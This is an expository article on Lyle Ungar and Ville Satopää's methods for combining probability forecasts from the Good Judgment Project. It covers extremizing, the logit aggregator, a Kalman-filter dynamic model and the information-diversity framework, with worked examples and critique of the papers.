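# Lyle Ungar's work with Ville Satopää on combining probability forecasts: the dynamic model and the information-diversity model

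## Averaging forecasts, and why the average is often too cautious

Forecast aggregation combines several people's probability forecasts of the same event into a single probability, called the aggregate forecast. For example, thirty analysts may give thirty different probabilities that a ceasefire will hold until June, but whoever has to act on their advice needs one number. Most people take the average. In the years after 2011, Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked with psychologists, statisticians and a mathematician on why that average tends to be too close to 50 percent, and on what to report instead.

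Ville Satopää, Ungar's doctoral student, was the first author of the main statistical papers. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) tracked a crowd's belief from day to day when most of its members report only once or twice. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) attributed disagreement among forecasters to the different information they use. Both papers build on simpler work about averages and use data from the same forecasting tournament.

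### The Good Judgment Project

The tournament began in September 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored it. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how five university groups recruited forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. Their own group was the Good Judgment Project. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. Those who answered enough questions earned a flat payment, $150 in the first year, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board.

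Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, randomly assigned more than 2,000 forecasters to different kinds of training and different ways of working: alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in teams, or in a prediction market, where participants trade on the outcome. They then tried adjusting the plain mean of the forecasts in three ways. They gave more weight to people who did well on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, gave less weight to old forecasts, and pushed the finished average away from 0.5. Pushing the average away from 0.5 helped most, and weighting by test scores helped least. The team counted the latter as good news, since few organisations have such scores for their experts.

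The project produced the best forecasts of the tournament two years in a row. Ungar's University of Pennsylvania page on the work, *Forecasting and group decision making*, credits "a large team". His co-authors include the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Jonathan Baron, the statisticians Shane Jensen and Dean Foster, and the mathematician Robin Pemantle.

### What makes a probability forecast good

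It is hard to judge a forecast of 0.7 from one event, so researchers look at many. Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In the time-series paper, Satopää and colleagues give the example of a region where it rains on 45% of days. Someone who forecasts 0.45 every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. These forecasts lack sharpness, which is the distance of forecasts from the base rate (the long-run frequency of such events). The aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

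The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. (Mellers and her co-authors add up the squared differences for both possible answers, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question and makes 2 the worst score.) If events of a certain kind really happen with frequency q, a forecast f earns on average

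(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot affect the second term. The first is smallest when f equals q, so a person who wants a low score does best to report an honest belief. For the same reason, an aggregate nearer to q gets a lower score in the long run than one farther away.

### Three forecasts and several ways to combine them

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their simple average, the unweighted mean of the probabilities, is 0.70.

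Forecasts don't have to be averaged on the probability scale, though, and a change of 0.01 on that scale matters much more near the ends than in the middle. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of being wrong, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly changes it. Log odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) with the natural logarithm, stretch out the ends of the scale. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, probabilities of 0 and 1 become minus and plus infinity, and the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is more than seventeen times as long as the step from 0.50 to 0.51. Probit scores have a similar effect. The probit score of p is the point on the standard normal curve with probability p to its left, so 0.5 again becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

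Averaging on either scale means converting each forecast, taking the mean and converting back. The three log odds are 0, 0.847 and 2.197, with a mean of 1.015, or 0.734 as a probability. The three probit scores are 0, 0.524 and 1.282, with a mean of 0.602, or 0.726 as a probability. Both results exceed the simple average of 0.70 because both scales stretch differences near 0 and 1, so the forecast of 0.9 raises the mean more.

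Each of these figures lies well inside the range of the three forecasts. Extremizing moves an aggregate away from 0.5, towards the nearer of 0 and 1. The simplest method is to multiply the average log odds by an extremizing factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, the mean log odds of 1.015 become 1.522, and the aggregate rises to 0.82.

| Method | Aggregate | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
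|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| Average probit score | 0.726 | 0.075 | 0.528 |
| Average log odds | 0.734 | 0.071 | 0.539 |
| Average log odds × 1.5 | 0.821 | 0.032 | 0.674 |

Extremizing, shown in the last row, more than halves the score when the event happens but makes it much worse when it does not. The aggregate closer to the real frequency scores better on average, so moving from 0.734 to 0.821 helps only if events with forecasts like these happen more than about 78% of the time, the midpoint between the two figures. Extremizing is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think that they do.

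### Calibrated forecasters, uncalibrated average

An average can be too cautious even when every forecast in it is calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, provided at least two of the forecasts get some weight.

Suppose two people forecast a long series of questions, half of which turn out yes. The first knows nothing about any of them and always says 0.5. The second is well informed and says 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. Events given 0.9 happen 90% of the time, and events given 0.1 happen 10% of the time. Both forecasters are calibrated. Their simple average is always 0.7 or 0.3, but the event happens 90% of the time when the average is 0.7 and 10% of the time when it is 0.3. Averaging log odds gives 0.75 and 0.25, which is better but still much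 too close to 0.5.

To show this in general, let m be the weighted average of the forecasts pᵢ, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so if every forecast is calibrated, the covariance of m with the outcome is the weighted mean of their variances, Σ wᵢ Var(pᵢ). This exceeds the variance of m by the expected value of Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − m)², which is positive whenever the forecasters disagree. The best straight-line prediction of the outcome from m therefore has a slope greater than 1, whereas calibration would require a slope of exactly 1. When the average is ten points from the base rate, the best straight-line prediction is more than ten points from it. In the example, where the slope is 2, it is twenty points away.

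The average needs correction because the forecasters disagree. If they all always gave the same number, the extra term would be zero. The argument also shows that "too close to the middle" strictly means too close to the base rate, which is 0.5 only when yes and no are equally common. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the point to forecasts of quantities, where a weighted average should move away from the outcome's overall mean.

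The theorem is about averages of the probabilities themselves. In their 2016 paper, Satopää and colleagues cite it for the broader claim that averages of log odds and probit scores are also underconfident. The example above is consistent with that claim, but a proof for one scale does not automatically apply to the others.

### Two reasons for the caution

The theorem leaves out the mistakes that real forecasters make. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) separates the effect of such mistakes from the effect of missing knowledge.

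Errors in individual forecasts can make the mean too cautious because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the right answer is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. One person gets it right, a second overstates the odds fourfold and a third understates them fourfold, so their forecasts are 0.9, 0.973 and 0.692. The two errors are equally large in log odds, but the overstatement could raise the probability by at most 0.1, while the understatement had much more room to lower it. The mean is 0.855. The median, the middle forecast, is still 0.9, and so is the forecast from averaging the log odds, because the errors cancel on that scale. Baron and his co-authors say that the median avoids this distortion, but only that average log odds "arguably" do. That qualification is sensible, since the errors cancel only if they are symmetrical in log odds, and they may not be.

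Missing knowledge instead gives forecasters good reason to stay near 0.5, if they know they have seen only a small part of the evidence. Ungar and his co-authors had made this point two years earlier by distinguishing irreducible uncertainty, which no one in the group can remove, from personal uncertainty, which comes from what a particular person happens not to know. Exchange rates involve little personal uncertainty, since experts do hardly better at forecasting them than a regular reader of the *Wall Street Journal*. A rigged election in an obscure country involves a lot, because somebody knows the result and most people do not. Each person is right to be cautious, but the group's forecast should be less cautious, because its members may together hold much more of the evidence than any one of them.

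Changing the scale does not fix this second problem. If ten people all say 0.7, each for a different good reason, then the mean, the median and the average log odds are all 0.7, but someone who had heard all ten reasons would probably go higher. Baron and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge distorts all three. Random error near the ends of the scale does not affect the median, so they treat any correction the median still needs as a sign of missing knowledge. The same transformation can roughly correct either the mean or the median, but each needs different settings.

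Ungar and colleagues tried to correct for personal uncertainty directly by asking forecasters how much they knew and weighting their forecasts accordingly. They gained little, because forecasters were poor at judging how their own knowledge compared with everyone else's. They also tried pushing each forecast toward 0 or 1 before averaging, which did much worse than averaging first and pushing afterwards. This was partly because a forecast of 0 or 1 has infinite log odds, so a single overconfident participant can outweigh all the others. Anyone who averages log odds has to trim such forecasts first, for example to 0.01 and 0.99.

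### A factor learned from past questions

How far to push remains open. In 2012 the team transformed the weighted mean with a strength of 3 to 4, on a scale where 1 means no change, and they did not suppose that this was best for every problem. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, put the choice on a more regular footing. They began with a model of the individual expert, in which the expert's log odds are the correct log odds divided by a constant a, plus random error. If a is greater than 1, experts lean towards 0.5 as a body, and their errors scatter around that cautious value. To recover the correct log odds one averages, which removes most of the scatter, and then multiplies by a, which undoes the caution:

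log(P/(1 − P)) = a × (1/N) × Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where P is the aggregate forecast and N the number of experts. This is the logit aggregator ("logit" is another word for log odds). The 0.82 above is its output for a = 1.5. A factor of 1 gives the plain average of log odds, and a factor below 1 would pull the aggregate back towards 0.5.

The two parts of the model match Baron's two reasons fairly well. Averaging on the log-odds scale deals with error, and the factor deals with missing knowledge. The model treats the caution as a bias in each expert, but Ranjan and Gneiting showed that it need not come from such a bias, because calibrated experts who know different things can produce the same pattern.

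An analyst estimates a from questions whose outcomes are already known, then applies it to new ones. Satopää and colleagues did this with forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events, and their aggregator beat several widely used alternatives. On the Brier score, the unadjusted average of log odds did better than the simple average and the median, and extremizing it did better still. The values of a that worked best in these data ranged from 1.161 to 3.921. For the forecasts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, that range gives aggregates from 0.76 to 0.98, so the data show that extremizing helps much more clearly than they show how much to extremize.

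The method estimates only one number, so it is unlikely to overfit past data. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still describes averaging log odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method. By 2016, however, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar were listing the logit aggregator among techniques that start from an implausible account of how people forecast and then correct the result ad hoc. The fitted factor measures how cautious past averages were, but it doesn't explain why they were cautious or show when a new group of forecasters differs from the old one. The formula also takes one probability from each expert, as though they had all reported on the same day, whereas the tournament's forecasts arrived over weeks and months.

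## Combining forecasts that arrive at different times

Between September 2011 and May 2013, 2,365 members of the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for 166 yes-or-no questions about world politics. The median question stayed open for 72 days and attracted almost 700 forecasters, but most of them gave only one forecast, and the mean was 1.8 per person per question. A question received about 13.5 forecasts on an average day, more than half of them from people who had not answered it before.

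Satopää and colleagues built their time-series model, the dynamic model, for data with gaps like these. Standard time-series methods predict a series from its own recent values, so they need an observation at nearly every point. One person rarely forecasts a question often enough to produce such a series. Averaging each day's forecasts does produce one, but the average can change even when nobody's opinion has. If Monday's thirteen forecasters average 0.55 and Tuesday's average 0.65, either news has changed people's minds or Tuesday's group is simply more confident. The same problem arises outside tournaments. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation surveys, notes that most advanced combination methods still require a fixed panel of forecasters.

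Ungar and colleagues found that some days had too few forecasters to rely on that day's forecasts alone, so the project's first remedy was to keep earlier forecasts and reduce their weight exponentially, usually with a time constant of a couple of days. With a constant of exactly two days, a two-day-old forecast has 37% of the weight of a new one, and a week-old forecast has 3%. This decay became a regular part of the project's methods. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017), teams' forecasts beat a prediction market once the researchers had combined them using decay, weights for past performance and recalibration. But decay alone doesn't correct the average's excessive caution, and it applies the same rate to questions where the news changes daily and questions where nothing happens for weeks.

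### A hidden belief that changes from day to day

The dynamic model contains a quantity that nobody observes, the crowd's belief X. It is the log odds that the event deserves on a given day, given all the information available by then. Satopää and colleagues treat the pooled opinion of a large and varied group as a reasonable substitute for that information. Two equations describe each question:

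Yᵢₜ = bⱼXₜ + vᵢₜ

Xₜ = γXₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the log odds of person i's forecast on day t, and bⱼ is the bias of that person's group, j. The noise vᵢₜ and the daily shock wₜ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variances σ² and τ², respectively. The first equation links the forecasts to the hidden belief, and the second describes how that belief changes from one day to the next.

The groups are based on how forecasters rated their own expertise on each question, from 1 ("not at all expert") to 5 ("extremely expert"). About 90% of the ratings were 3 or lower, and only 2% were 5. Each group has one b for all 166 questions, because some questions had hardly any forecasters in the top group. A b below 1 means that the group is underconfident, with log odds closer to zero than the hidden belief. If X is 1.69, a probability of 0.84, a group with a b of 0.6 gives forecasts centred on log odds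 of 1.015, a probability of 0.73. A b above 1 means that the group is overconfident.

The other parameters differ from question to question. When γ is above 1, the belief drifts away from 0.5 as the closing date approaches. With a γ of 1.02, log odds of 1 (a probability of 0.73) grow to 1.81 (0.86) after thirty days if there are no shocks. The initial 0.73 may still have been right, because an event with that probability will usually come to look nearly certain and sometimes nearly impossible, and the average of those later log odds is further from zero than the initial log odds.

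The model estimates disagreement among people (σ²) separately from change in the world (τ²). One question asked whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify the expansion of the European bailout fund by 1 November 2011. Its estimated σ² was 2.43, so if the crowd's belief were 0.5 and the group had no bias, about two-thirds of forecasts would fall between 0.17 and 0.83. Its τ² was 0.269, so a typical daily shock would move the belief from 0.50 to 0.63. Another question asked whether the Nikkei share index would close at or above 9,500 on 30 September 2011. Its σ² was 1.77 and its τ² only 0.039, so a typical shock would move the belief from 0.50 to 0.55. Satopää and colleagues conclude that the bailout question was inherently harder than the Nikkei question. This is plausible because ratification depended on many governments, but two examples cannot establish that either variance measures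 difficulty.

### Fitting the model

Forecasts alone cannot determine b and X separately, because only their product enters the first equation. Doubling every group's b and halving the hidden path, including its shocks, leaves the forecasts just as likely. A crowd that says 0.7 may be cautious about a very likely event or accurate about a fairly likely one, and telling which requires data on outcomes. Satopää and colleagues therefore fit the model in two steps, a procedure they call Sample-And-Calibrate.

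The sampling step does not use the outcomes. It fixes b at 1 for one reference group and estimates everything else relative to that group. The hidden path comes from a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. Each day the filter predicts X from the previous day's estimate, then moves the prediction towards any new forecasts.

Suppose b and γ are both 1 and the model predicts log odds of 0.50 for today, with a variance of 0.10. Five forecasts then arrive with average log odds of 1.00. If σ² is 2, the variance of that average is 0.40, so the new forecasts get a weight of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.40), or 0.2, and the estimate rises to 0.60. Twenty forecasts with the same average would get a weight of 0.5 and raise the estimate to 0.75. If nobody forecasts, the estimate stays at 0.50 but becomes less certain overnight, so the next forecasts count for more. An exponentially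 weighted moving average gives each day's mean the same weight whether it comes from five people or twenty.

The filter needs values for σ², τ², γ and the remaining biases, which nobody knows in advance. To estimate them, a Gibbs sampler draws a plausible hidden path given the current parameter values, draws new parameter values given that path, and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. To draw each path, it runs the filter forwards and then works backwards, so that later forecasts help to estimate earlier days. The average of the drawn paths is the estimated path. The group biases act as weights when the sampler estimates the path. If two groups have equal noise but one has half the b of the other, a forecast from that group carries a quarter as much information about X.

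The calibration step uses questions whose outcomes are known. It divides every estimated path by the same number β and finds the β that gives the best total score over all questions and days. The score has to be proper, meaning that reporting one's true probability gives the best score on average. Satopää and colleagues tried the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. One question would not be enough, because if its path stayed on the correct side of 0.5 throughout, the score would keep improving as β shrank towards zero and every probability moved towards certainty.

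The chosen β estimates the reference group's real bias, and dividing the log odds by a β below 1 extremizes the forecast. For example, the forecasts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have average log odds of 1.015. With a hypothetical bias of 0.6, the corrected value is 1.015/0.6 = 1.69, and the aggregate forecast rises from 0.73 to 0.84. This is the same as using an extremizing factor of 1.67 in the logit aggregator, except that here the correction applies to a path the filter has already smoothed.

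### Zeros, reversed questions and the reference group

Each of the 166 questions had at least one forecast of 0 and one of 1, which Satopää and colleagues trimmed to 0.01 and 0.99. Other reasonable limits gave similar results, although the choice slightly changed the estimated underconfidence.

They also balanced the outcomes, because a method fitted mainly to one kind of event can become accurate on that kind but less accurate on the rest. They reversed some questions, so that "will the fund be ratified?" became "will the fund fail to be ratified?" and a forecast of 0.8 became 0.2. This left 83 questions with each answer, yes or no. The dynamic model is symmetrical around log odds of zero, so reversing a question should not change its score. Balancing matters more for rival methods without that symmetry, and for reading calibration plots, where it makes the base rate 0.5.

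Choosing the reference group was harder. Satopää and colleagues studied this choice with simulated data, in which they knew the true hidden path. Fifty simulated experts in five groups forecast between 20 and 100 questions, with varying amounts of bias and noise. The version calibrated with the logarithmic score missed the true probability by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for a moving average. Performance was worse when the experts were underconfident than when they were overconfident. The researchers explain that a very underconfident group's log odds lie near zero, where noise easily carries them to the wrong side of zero, and the calibration step can stretch or shrink a path but can't move it across. They advise choosing the group likely to have the largest b as the reference.

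The problem is real, but it is less certain that choosing a different reference group would fix it. According to the model's equations, a different group mostly rescales the path, which does not move it across zero either, and the paper has no experiment comparing reference groups. The simulated experts also forecast every day, so the simulation shows only that the procedure can recover a hidden path from plentiful data. Sparse data is covered only by the test on real forecasts.

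### The test on new questions

For that test, Satopää and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 166 questions into ten sets and scored each method on every set after fitting it on the other nine. Starting on the second day of each question, every method produced a daily probability using only the forecasts made so far. This gave 17,475 daily Brier scores per method.

The competing methods included a moving average of the probabilities, with weights for the expertise groups, and moving versions of two extremizing rules. These rules were the logit aggregator and Ranjan and Gneiting's rule, which reshapes an average with a curve taken from the beta distribution. The researchers also ran the dynamic model with every b fixed at 1, which smooths the forecasts without correcting their bias, and a fully Bayesian version that estimates the hidden paths and β together.

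| Method | Mean Brier score by day | Mean by question | By day, questions open 30 days or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic model, calibrated with the logarithmic score | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.056 |
| Fully Bayesian version | 0.097 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| Dynamic model without bias correction | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
| Moving logit aggregator | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.061 |
| Moving beta-transformed average | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.057 |
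| Moving average | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.080 |

The mean by day gives long questions more influence, while the mean by question counts each question equally. The calibrated model scored 14% lower than the moving average on one measure and 20% lower on the other. Surprisingly, the dynamic model without bias correction narrowly beat both moving extremizing rules over the full set of questions, even though those rules were tuned on past outcomes and it was not. How a method handles time seems to matter here, as well as how far it extremizes. The comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of handling time from other differences, because the uncorrected model also averages log odds while the moving average works with probabilities.

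It is hard to tell how reliable these rankings are. The paper lists a "standard error" beside each mean, such as 0.191 beside 0.096, but numbers that large must describe the spread of the individual scores. Dividing 0.191 by the square root of 17,475 would give a standard error of about 0.001, which is far too small, because a question with bad scores one day usually has bad scores the next. The means by question are safer to use. Their spread of 0.142 over 166 questions implies a standard error of about 0.011, larger than the gap of 0.007 between the calibrated and uncorrected models. Since all methods were tested on the same questions, the proper test would use the difference in scores on each question, which the paper does not give. The calibrated model's lead over the moving average is fairly persuasive, but the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

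The calibration plots also support the correction. On new questions, the calibrated model's probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies, with only a few points just outside the range expected by chance. Without the correction, the probabilities were much too close to 0.5.

### Underconfident groups

The estimated b was below 1 in all five expertise groups, and the group that rated itself most expert was the least underconfident. Satopää and colleagues estimated a 0.87 probability that underconfidence fell at every step up the expertise scale. The two lowest groups were indistinguishable, and merging them brought this probability close to 1. The researchers suggest that people who know little about a subject are poor at judging how little they know. This agrees with the earlier finding by Ungar and colleagues that weighting forecasts by self-rated expertise helped only marginally.

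This result does not contradict the many psychological studies that have found experts overconfident. The model compares a group's forecasts with a belief based on the whole crowd's information, which nobody in the group has in full. For example, a forecaster's 70% forecasts might come true 70% of the time, on questions where the crowd's pooled evidence would justify 84%. Her log odds are half the crowd's, so in the model she has a b of 0.5, even though she is perfectly calibrated and makes the best use of what she knows. An underconfident group can also contain many overconfident people. Satopää and colleagues warn that drawing conclusions about individuals from the group figures would be an ecological fallacy. They did not estimate a bias for each person, because most people gave one forecast per question and there was no clear way to check the estimates.

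### Where the model goes wrong

The fully Bayesian version was well calibrated on the questions used to fit it, but it overcorrected on new ones, making its forecasts overconfident. This is probably because it uses the outcomes when estimating the hidden paths, so the paths can shift towards known answers, which open questions don't have. Sample-And-Calibrate uses the outcomes only to choose β. The fully Bayesian version still had the best score on questions open for 30 days or fewer. Those questions involved little uncertainty, so its bold forecasts were right often enough to outweigh a few large penalties. Anyone who tuned a method only on easy questions would probably extremize too much.

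Another limit is that the model must be refitted for every new forecast. Drawing 1,000 samples for 50 questions, each with 50 experts and 100 days, took about 215 seconds on an ordinary computer, which is fast enough for a daily report but not for a rapid stream of forecasts. Satopää and colleagues suggested developing a filter that updates the estimate as each forecast arrives, with some loss of accuracy in estimating the biases.

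Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful too. It holds the variance σ² constant for the life of a question, although forecasters ought to disagree less as the answer becomes obvious. It also assumes that shocks are normally distributed with constant variance, which makes a very large jump almost impossible on a question where shocks are usually small. If a prime minister suddenly resigns, the filter will at first treat much of the change in the forecasts as noise.

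Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, start from such jumps. Their method estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed, weights each forecast by the probability that it came after that change, and takes the weighted median. On 650 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its mean Brier score was 0.137, against 0.143 for the unweighted median and 0.151 for a median with exponentially decaying weights (lower is better). The decay was fast, with an expected ten forecasts between changes on questions that attracted an average of 893. The result is therefore stronger evidence against discarding old forecasts too quickly than against decay in general. Hassoun and colleagues did not test the dynamic model.

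The most important assumption is that errors are independent between people and between days. One participant gave 131 forecasts on a single question, and the model treats the error in each as independent, as if each forecast came from a different person. If a hundred people misread the same newspaper report in the same way, the filter treats their forecasts as a hundred separate measurements, so its estimate reflects their shared mistake with very little uncertainty. In their 2016 paper, Satopää and colleagues called it hard to believe that forecasters observe one true probability with independent noise. People also copy one another. In *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data*, Keppo and Satopää (2024) modelled forecasters who receive partly overlapping streams of information and try to be accurate while staying close to everyone else's forecasts. When they fitted such a model to surveys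 of share-price forecasts, they estimated that forecasters devoted 37% of their effort, on average, to staying close to the others.

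## Combining forecasts that rest on different information

A bag holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two people must say how likely it is to be the two-headed coin. Each sees one flip of the drawn coin, which comes up heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely as the fair one to land heads, so both correctly answer 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the right aggregate is also 2/3, because the second forecast adds no information. If they watched separate flips, the second heads doubles the odds from 2:1 to 4:1, and the right aggregate is 4/5.

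Satopää and colleagues use this example in their 2016 paper to show that we can't tell how to combine forecasts from the forecasts alone. Both cases produce the same pair of numbers, so any fixed rule, whether it averages or extremizes, gives the wrong answer in at least one of them. We also need to know the information overlap, the share of one forecaster's information that another also uses.

A second example in the paper shows that knowing how forecasters' information overlaps is sometimes not enough to find the right aggregate. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D. One forecaster learns only whether the state is A or B, and the other learns only whether it is A or C, so neither learns anything about what the other knows. Suppose also that the event has a probability of 0.7 in A, 0.5 in B and C, and 0.3 in D. When the state is A, both forecasters say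 0.6, and the right aggregate is 0.7. If the four probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, each forecaster still makes the same forecast in every state, but when both say 0.6 the right aggregate is 0.4. Nobody combining real forecasts will know this much detail, so Satopää and colleagues conclude that one has to assume some plausible general pattern of overlap.

### What the forecasters know and what their forecasts reveal

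Their general theory, the partial information framework, defines each forecast as the probability of the event given the information that the forecaster uses. This amounts to assuming only that forecasts are calibrated within a shared probability model, because a calibrated forecast is always the probability of the event given at least the forecast itself. All forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, so two people who give different numbers must be using different information, though they may have had access to the same information. For example, someone who thinks that only the economy decides elections may read the same newspapers as everyone else and ignore most of what is in them.

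The framework has two standards for judging an aggregate. The oracular aggregator is the probability of the event given all the information that any of the forecasters used. If one person knows facts A and B and another knows B and C, it uses A, B and C, and counts B once. Nobody can do better with the group's information, but whoever combines the forecasts usually sees only the numbers. The revealed aggregator is the probability of the event given those numbers, and is the best anyone can do without asking the forecasters for more. Calculating it still requires knowing how information is spread among the forecasters, which is missing in the coin example.

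Even the best combination of the reports can fall far short of the oracular aggregator. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, describe a case in which 100 people forecast a quantity rather than an event. The quantity is the sum of 101 independent random numbers of equal variance. Each forecaster knows one private number and one number that everybody knows, and reports the sum of the two. The oracular aggregator gets the quantity exactly right, but the best possible use of the 100 reports explains only about 4% of its variance, because nobody can cleanly separate the shared number from the private ones using the reports alone. Asking one forecaster to predict another's report solves the problem. She knows nothing about the other's private number, so her answer is the shared number, and subtracting it from each report gives the private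 numbers. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one well-chosen additional question per forecaster is enough in less tidy cases, although some of these questions may require long chains of reasoning about what other people believe.

### Disagreement as noise and disagreement as information

Earlier models of forecasting mostly explained disagreement by measurement error. In these models, the event has one true probability, and each forecaster observes it, or its log odds or probit score, with independent random error, so averaging is the natural remedy. In *Warning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for general readers, Satopää compares this to one person measuring a book several times with a ruler. A thousand people predicting the demand for a new product are more like a thousand different instruments, and their answers differ for reasons that have little to do with measurement error.

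The 2016 paper argues more formally against the measurement-error model. Averages estimate the supposed true probability instead of the outcome, so they lose the calibration of the individual forecasts. An average always falls within the range of the individual forecasts, but the coin example shows that the right answer may lie outside it. Even if a true probability exists, the model implausibly assumes that forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and differ only by many small mistakes.

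This criticism partly applies to the dynamic model of 2014. The model's hidden belief represents the crowd's pooled information, much as the oracular aggregator does. But Satopää and colleagues treated every departure from that belief, apart from a bias shared within each expertise group, as random noise caused by momentary optimism, false beliefs or other misconceptions. The objection about implausible noise therefore applies in full. The first two objections have less force, since the calibration step corrects the average's underconfidence and can move it outside the range of the forecasts.

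The two models therefore respond to disagreement in opposite ways. Suppose the forecasts on a question become more scattered while their average stays the same. In the dynamic model, greater scatter means noisier evidence, so the filter gives the new forecasts less weight and stays closer to its previous estimate. In the information-diversity model, greater scatter suggests that people know different things, so the aggregate should move further from 0.5. The same difference applies to one person's forecasts over many questions. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Partial Information Framework* that a calibrated forecaster's answers vary more from question to question as she learns more, whereas standard models treat extra variance as noise.

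Real crowds surely contain both noise and differences in information, which are close to the two reasons for extremizing that Baron and his co-authors distinguished. Each model leaves one of them out. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), averaging forecasts can reduce error but cannot aggregate information, while methods based on the partial information framework treat all variation as information. Using either on the wrong kind of disagreement makes the aggregate worse. A later method, *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, allows for both noise and differences in information.

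### A pool of small pieces of evidence

To derive a formula from the theory, Satopää and colleagues had to assume a specific pattern of information. They treat all the evidence about an event as a pool of many small pieces, some in favour and some against. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and knows nothing about the rest. Sums of many small independent pieces follow a normal distribution whatever the pieces are, so the researchers did not need to specify whether they come from books, interviews or memory.

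Let the whole pool have a variance of 1, and let δ be the share of it that a forecaster uses. If the pieces she sees add up to X, the remaining pieces have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − δ, so the probability that the total is positive is

p = Φ(X / √(1 − δ)),

where Φ converts a probit score back into a probability. Someone who uses 30% of the evidence and finds that it adds up to 0.5 has a probit score of 0.60 and says 0.72.

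The share δ also determines how close a person's forecasts tend to be to 0 or 1. A forecaster with a δ of 0 knows nothing and always says 0.5. With a δ of 0.3, about two-thirds of the forecasts lie between 0.26 and 0.74. With a δ of 0.5, they spread evenly from 0 to 1, and with a δ of 0.7, they cluster near 0 and 1. A forecaster with a δ of 1 knows everything, so they always say 0 or 1 and are always right.

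### How often extremizing helps

In this model, the ideal extremizing factor is the probit score of the oracular aggregator divided by the average probit score. It varies from question to question even when the overlap stays the same, because it depends on the content of the evidence.

In Proposition 4.2 of their 2016 paper, Satopää and colleagues state that the ideal factor follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean, and that the centre of the distribution is never below 1. The centre is also the median, so whenever it is above 1, the average probit score is more likely to need extremizing than not. They also state that the centre is exactly 1 when all forecasters use equal amounts of information, but they show in the proof that the forecasters must all use the same information. For example, two people who each use a different 30% of the evidence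 use equal amounts, but their ideal factor is always 2.65.

Most cases are less clear-cut. Suppose two people each use 30% of the evidence and share half of what they use. The ideal factor is centred at 1.50 and exceeds 1 in 74% of cases. In the other 26%, even slight extremizing moves the aggregate away from the ideal. These include the 11% of cases in which the factor is negative, meaning that the combined evidence points the opposite way from the average. This can happen because the average counts the shared evidence twice, once for each person.

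If the model is right, the proposition therefore supports moving the combined forecast slightly away from 0.5, as this is more likely to help than hurt. It does not show that a large move helps, since a factor of 3 overshoots badly if the ideal is 1.2. The ideal factor for a particular group depends on δ and the overlap, and the proposition does not give its size.

### A formula for the extremizing factor

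A complete description of the overlap among many people needs a very large number of parameters. Satopää and colleagues simplify by assuming that every forecaster uses the same share δ of the evidence and that any two of them have the same overlap λ. An overlap of 0 means that they share nothing, and an overlap of 1 means that they all use the same evidence. For N forecasters, the revealed aggregator then multiplies the average probit score by

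g√(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / ((N − 1)λ + 1).

The quantity g works like an effective number of independent forecasters. It equals N when they share no information and 1 when they share all of it. The product gδ is the fraction of the whole pool of information that the forecasts together recover, so 1 − gδ is the fraction that remains unknown. As gδ approaches 1, the aggregate approaches certainty. Unlike the ideal factor, this factor does not vary with the evidence, because it uses only what can be inferred from the forecasts.

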